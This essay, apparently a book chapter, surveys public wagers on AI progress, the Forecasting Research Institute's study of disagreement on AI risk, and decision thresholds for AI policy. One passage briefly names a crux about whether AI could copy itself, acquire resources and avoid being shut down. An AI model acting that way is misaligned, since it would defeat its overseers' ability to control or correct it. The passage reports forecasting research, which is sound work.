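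A single probability can hide how little anyone knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, and only one of them has a star, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A defence minister ought to hear both figures, because a plan that is sensible at 17 per cent may be reckless at 67. But each side still has to name one number to be scored, or it can claim afterwards that the result fell within its range.

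### Caplan's exams

ChatGPT got a D on the exam that the economist Bryan Caplan had set his labour economics students in autumn 2022. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95 per cent of new technologies fall far short of their promise, and bet $500 that AI would be no exception. Matthew Barnett, who then worked at Epoch AI, would win if an AI got an A on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterm exams by 30 January 2029. Caplan would mark the exams, but Barnett could appeal to another economist if an exam was flawed or the marking unfair.

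Three months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A and only three students had done better. Caplan admitted in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year and only an even chance of an A by 2029. He first suspected that his blog post had got into the training data, so he tried an exam from a course he had never taught before. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that the model got the highest mark in the class.

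"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote. He did not formally concede, because he saw a 10 to 15 per cent chance of still winning by luck, but he has effectively lost the bet. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, credits him with 24 wins in a row until then.

The bet settled whether AI could pass a certain kind of exam, but not what AI would do to the world. Caplan's mistake was to apply a rule about the effects of technologies to a question about capability. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he still scoffs at the idea that AI will cause human extinction. He has paid an opponent $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still there in 2030.

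### Alexander's pictures

In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander thought slightly better models would fix this. A reader called Vitor thought it would take a real understanding of the world, and they bet $100. Under the terms set out in Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a model would get five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and produce ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail for three of the five prompts.

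Alexander announced victory after three months. Readers objected, so the data-labelling company Surge AI asked its staff to judge, and they decided that only one of the five prompts had succeeded. The object on the llama's tail looked more like a globe than what the prompt specified, and the basketball, which should have been red, was rather orange. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited.

One prompt was also ambiguous. It asked for "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", which does not say who is wearing the hat. Surge AI's graders decided that it belonged on the cat, and in January 2024 they gave the best model two out of five. Late that year, Alexander counted three successes for Google's Imagen 3, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right, which ended the argument. The agreed judge, a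 writer known as Gwern, accepted a slightly yellowish ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Gary Marcus conceded that Alexander had won but disputed his article's implication that AI had mastered composition. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He also asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row.

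Both men have a point. Vitor had said that solving the problem would take something close to full human intelligence, and a model without it solved the agreed version. But five fixed prompts were a poor sample of "composition", and the bet would have been better if the judge had written new ones on the last day. Marcus then predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in under an hour, so a fair test would be whether someone could find six in an hour with the best model of December 2027.

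### The bet that ends in 2027

Marcus has a larger bet with the same deadline against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by then. A competent adult could do four: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert's skill: writing sound legal briefs and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who cannot program. The last four are to write a Pulitzer-standard book, write an Oscar-standard screenplay, make a Nobel-standard discovery, and translate mathematicians' proofs into a form a computer can check.

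Even if AI manages all seven tasks that don't involve a prize, Brundage still needs at least one that does. The two men also limited the resources for each task, suggesting about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and ruled out using ten completely separate systems.

They have already amended the wording to say that the biographies should match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. After a mathematician raised concerns, they softened the proof task to 20 papers that rely only, or almost only, on results already in the computer's library. They published both changes well before the deadline.

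The bet is still open, with almost 13 months to run. AI has come closest on mathematics and unfamiliar games, and the most likely argument is over "little or no human involvement", which all three prize-level tasks require. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, does not mention the wager, but argues that the proof needed months of expert guidance and that AI could not have found it alone. If he is right, the most celebrated AI result of the year would not count. He also says the proof has yet to yield a new technique, which would matter for whether it was "paradigm-shifting". Judges accepted by both men will have to decide such points. Even simple rules can be hard to apply to AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute promised $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis over 25 years ago, and the Israeli newspaper Globes reports that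 the institute is unsure whether to pay, because it wrote its rules before the age of AI.

The stakes in a bet show roughly how confident each side has to be for the bet to make sense. If someone risks *a* to win *b*, they break even when their chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

| Bettor who expects the event | Event | Risks | To win | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | AI gets three of five prompts right | $100 | $100 | 50% |
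| Barnett | AI gets As on Caplan's exams | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| Brundage | AI does eight of ten tasks | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| Tamay Besiroglu | AI writes papers of top-journal standard | $250 | $750 | 25% |

Brundage therefore gave very generous odds. In an early snapshot of the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. But the odds in the bet are weak evidence of what either man believes. Both promised to give the money to charity whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake, and some people will pay a few thousand dollars for publicity.

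### Conceding, and testing the other side

Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made his bet with the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt in March 2025. Litt doubted that AI would independently write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2030. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt conceded in August 2026, before any model had written such a paper, because he expected one to do so very soon.

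Litt's concession is a model for others because he explained what he had got wrong. He had expected slower progress, and he had thought that a machine able to write one such paper could write any of them. The second mistake was more interesting, because models turned out to do excellent work in a small part of mathematics while still lacking many human skills. Litt also judged his own bet, which would normally be a flaw, but his ruling is easy to believe because it went against him.

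Enthusiasts should be equally candid. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the latter on a podcast. When Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, critics offered him a bet. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* describes how the stake rose to $10 million when an investor joined in. A refusal to bet proves little, especially from a billionaire, but the offer left a clear record of what each side expected.

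Sceptics who call AI a bubble can face the same kind of test. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* records a wager in which the sceptic staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. The sceptic thought the chance was about a quarter and the opponent about 4 per cent, so both expected to profit at odds that break even at 17 per cent. They defined a crash by the revenue of three companies, and one condition was that Nvidia's data-centre sales fall below $8.5 billion in a quarter. The opponent has already asked for payment. But the bet was about customers' spending, while most arguments about bubbles are about prices. AI shares fell sharply in November while AI companies' sales kept growing, so an investor could have lost a great deal of money without the bet's conditions for a crash being met.

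### An attempt to find the crux

Bets show that people disagree, but not always why. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower method in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were all specialists, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

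The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The arguments had little to do with even this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after GPT-4.

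Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. A person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring development. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. For a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent, an alarming development with the same 20 per cent chance might raise the estimate to 3.37 per cent, and the estimate might fall to 0.41 per cent if the development didn't happen.

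One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects and many of the most debated capabilities were weak cruxes. The worried participants most wanted to know whether research could make AI safe, while the sceptics most wanted to know about demonstrations of harm and new lethal technologies.

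The worried group and the sceptics largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both gave roughly a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of this gap to general outlook, since the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory.

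The study was about extinction, so its percentages don't apply to the ranking of states. It had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly. Still, it is a reason not to expect the next benchmark result to end the argument about world power, since informed people can agree on what machines will be able to do but differ by four centuries on what follows.

### "AI is hype and will not matter to geopolitics"

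This sentence combines at least two claims, and nobody can test it as it stands. Four dated questions can replace it. The thresholds below are suggestions, and the probabilities for a sceptic (S) and an enthusiast (E) are invented.

| Subject | Question | Judge | Late 2026 | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2028, will a model meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on half the tasks in its office-work test? | Epoch AI | No model meets the standard on any task | 30% | 70% |
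| Earnings | Will OpenAI and Anthropic together have sales of $250bn in 2028, and both make an operating profit? | Audited accounts | Combined sales of about $105bn a year | 25% | 60% |
| Adoption | In a survey by the end of 2028, will fewer than half of firms report that AI has had no effect on jobs or productivity? | The economists who surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, using the same wording | More than 80% report no effect | 20% | 50% |
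| State power | By the end of 2031, will AI have given one great power a major advantage that its main rival could not match or cancel for two years? | Five of seven specialists: two from each side, and three whom those four choose | No public evidence of one | 5% | 40% |

If AI can do Epoch's open-ended office work, that would refute the claim that machines cannot do such work. It would not show that any state had gained an advantage, since rivals might have equally good models within months. If AI cannot do the work, that would support Marcus, but AI would still matter to armies, because neither target-finding drones nor the attacks on cryptography needed that ability.

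If the companies reach $250 billion at a profit, customers clearly want the product and "hype" is a poor description of it, though shareholders could still have overpaid. If the companies fall short, the reason matters, as it would in a crash.

If fewer firms reported that AI had no effect, that would be moderate evidence against the view that diffusion takes decades. It would not be strong evidence, because managers can misjudge the effect, as METR's programmers did when they thought AI had made them faster. Separate results for the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia would be more useful, because only the differences between these countries bear on their rank in world power. If the share of firms reporting no effect did not fall, that would hardly help to decide between the two sides, and the same is true of the missing productivity boom.

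Only the last question is about the ranking of states. A yes would refute the sentence, while a no would count against predictions of a decisive lead by then but would not contradict Horowitz's modest claim. A no could also be mistaken, because the panel could not count an advantage that an intelligence agency had kept secret. This question is also the hardest to judge, so the panel needs members whom neither side chose.

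Both people should then say how the answers to the earlier questions would change their estimate for state power. Suppose a yes on capability would raise the enthusiast's estimate from 40 to 50 per cent. To be consistent, a no would have to lower it to about 17 per cent, given how likely the enthusiast thinks a yes is. The sceptic might go from 5 to 8 per cent after a yes and to just under 4 after a no. Capability is then a crux for the enthusiast but barely one for the sceptic, so another year of arguing about benchmarks will not bring them together. It would be more useful to ask what would raise the sceptic's estimate from 5 to 30 per cent.

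### Decisions that cannot wait

Governments have to set budgets and export rules before 2031. Suppose the strong claim has probability *p*, treating an ordinary technology as decisive does harm *A*, and treating a decisive technology as ordinary does harm *B*. If a forceful policy would prevent all of *B*, it is worth adopting when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If *B* is nine times *A*, the threshold is 10 per cent.

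*B* could be enormous, since losing a race for a decisive weapon might mean accepting a rival's terms for generations. But *A* can be very large too, so governments should not always act as if AI were decisive. Money is the smaller part of *A*, though it matters to a poor country that cuts sanitation to pay for data centres. Governments that believe they are in a race may skip safety tests, override their own courts and voters, or sabotage a rival's laboratory. If they start a war to prevent a lead that would never have mattered, they cannot undo it. If *A* is half of *B*, the threshold in the example rises from 10 per cent to a third. Forceful policies may also fail, or bring on the danger they were meant to prevent, which raises the threshold further.

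The two sides can often agree on what to do without agreeing on *p*. One of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. Measures against more ordinary dangers can also make sense on both views. Weak cryptography needs replacing even if AI is not decisive, because quantum computers threaten much of it too. Banks, hospitals and power companies need more people to test and install software repairs, and a way to keep working by hand when a repair goes wrong. Better security at AI laboratories is worth having whether it protects a military lead or only ordinary trade secrets. Training more engineers is the main recommendation of Ding's theory, and a country with a decisive model would still need people to put it to use.

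Measuring AI's use and abilities is inexpensive and useful whoever is right. Statistical agencies can ask firms the same question every year, and independent testers can get regular access to unreleased models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's social effects are too unpredictable to forecast reliably, so governments should prepare to react quickly. That is also good advice for people who believe the strong claim, because if they are right, governments will have the least time to react.

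Other measures, such as merging a country's AI companies into a secret state project or threatening to attack a rival's data centres, are justified only if the strong claim is likely to be true. Chip controls fall somewhere in between. A government can lift them in a day, but by then the rival may have built a chip industry it would not otherwise have had.

Governments could decide now what evidence would change their policy on these measures. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, calls the Riemann hypothesis the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign. But naming a sign is of limited use if nobody has said what they will do when it appears. A government might announce that it will seek emergency talks with its rivals and tighten control of its own laboratories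 if independent testers find AI research going five times as fast as it would without AI. At Anthropic in October, it was going about twice as fast. The government could add that it will end its emergency subsidies if the testers' figure is still below two at the end of 2028.
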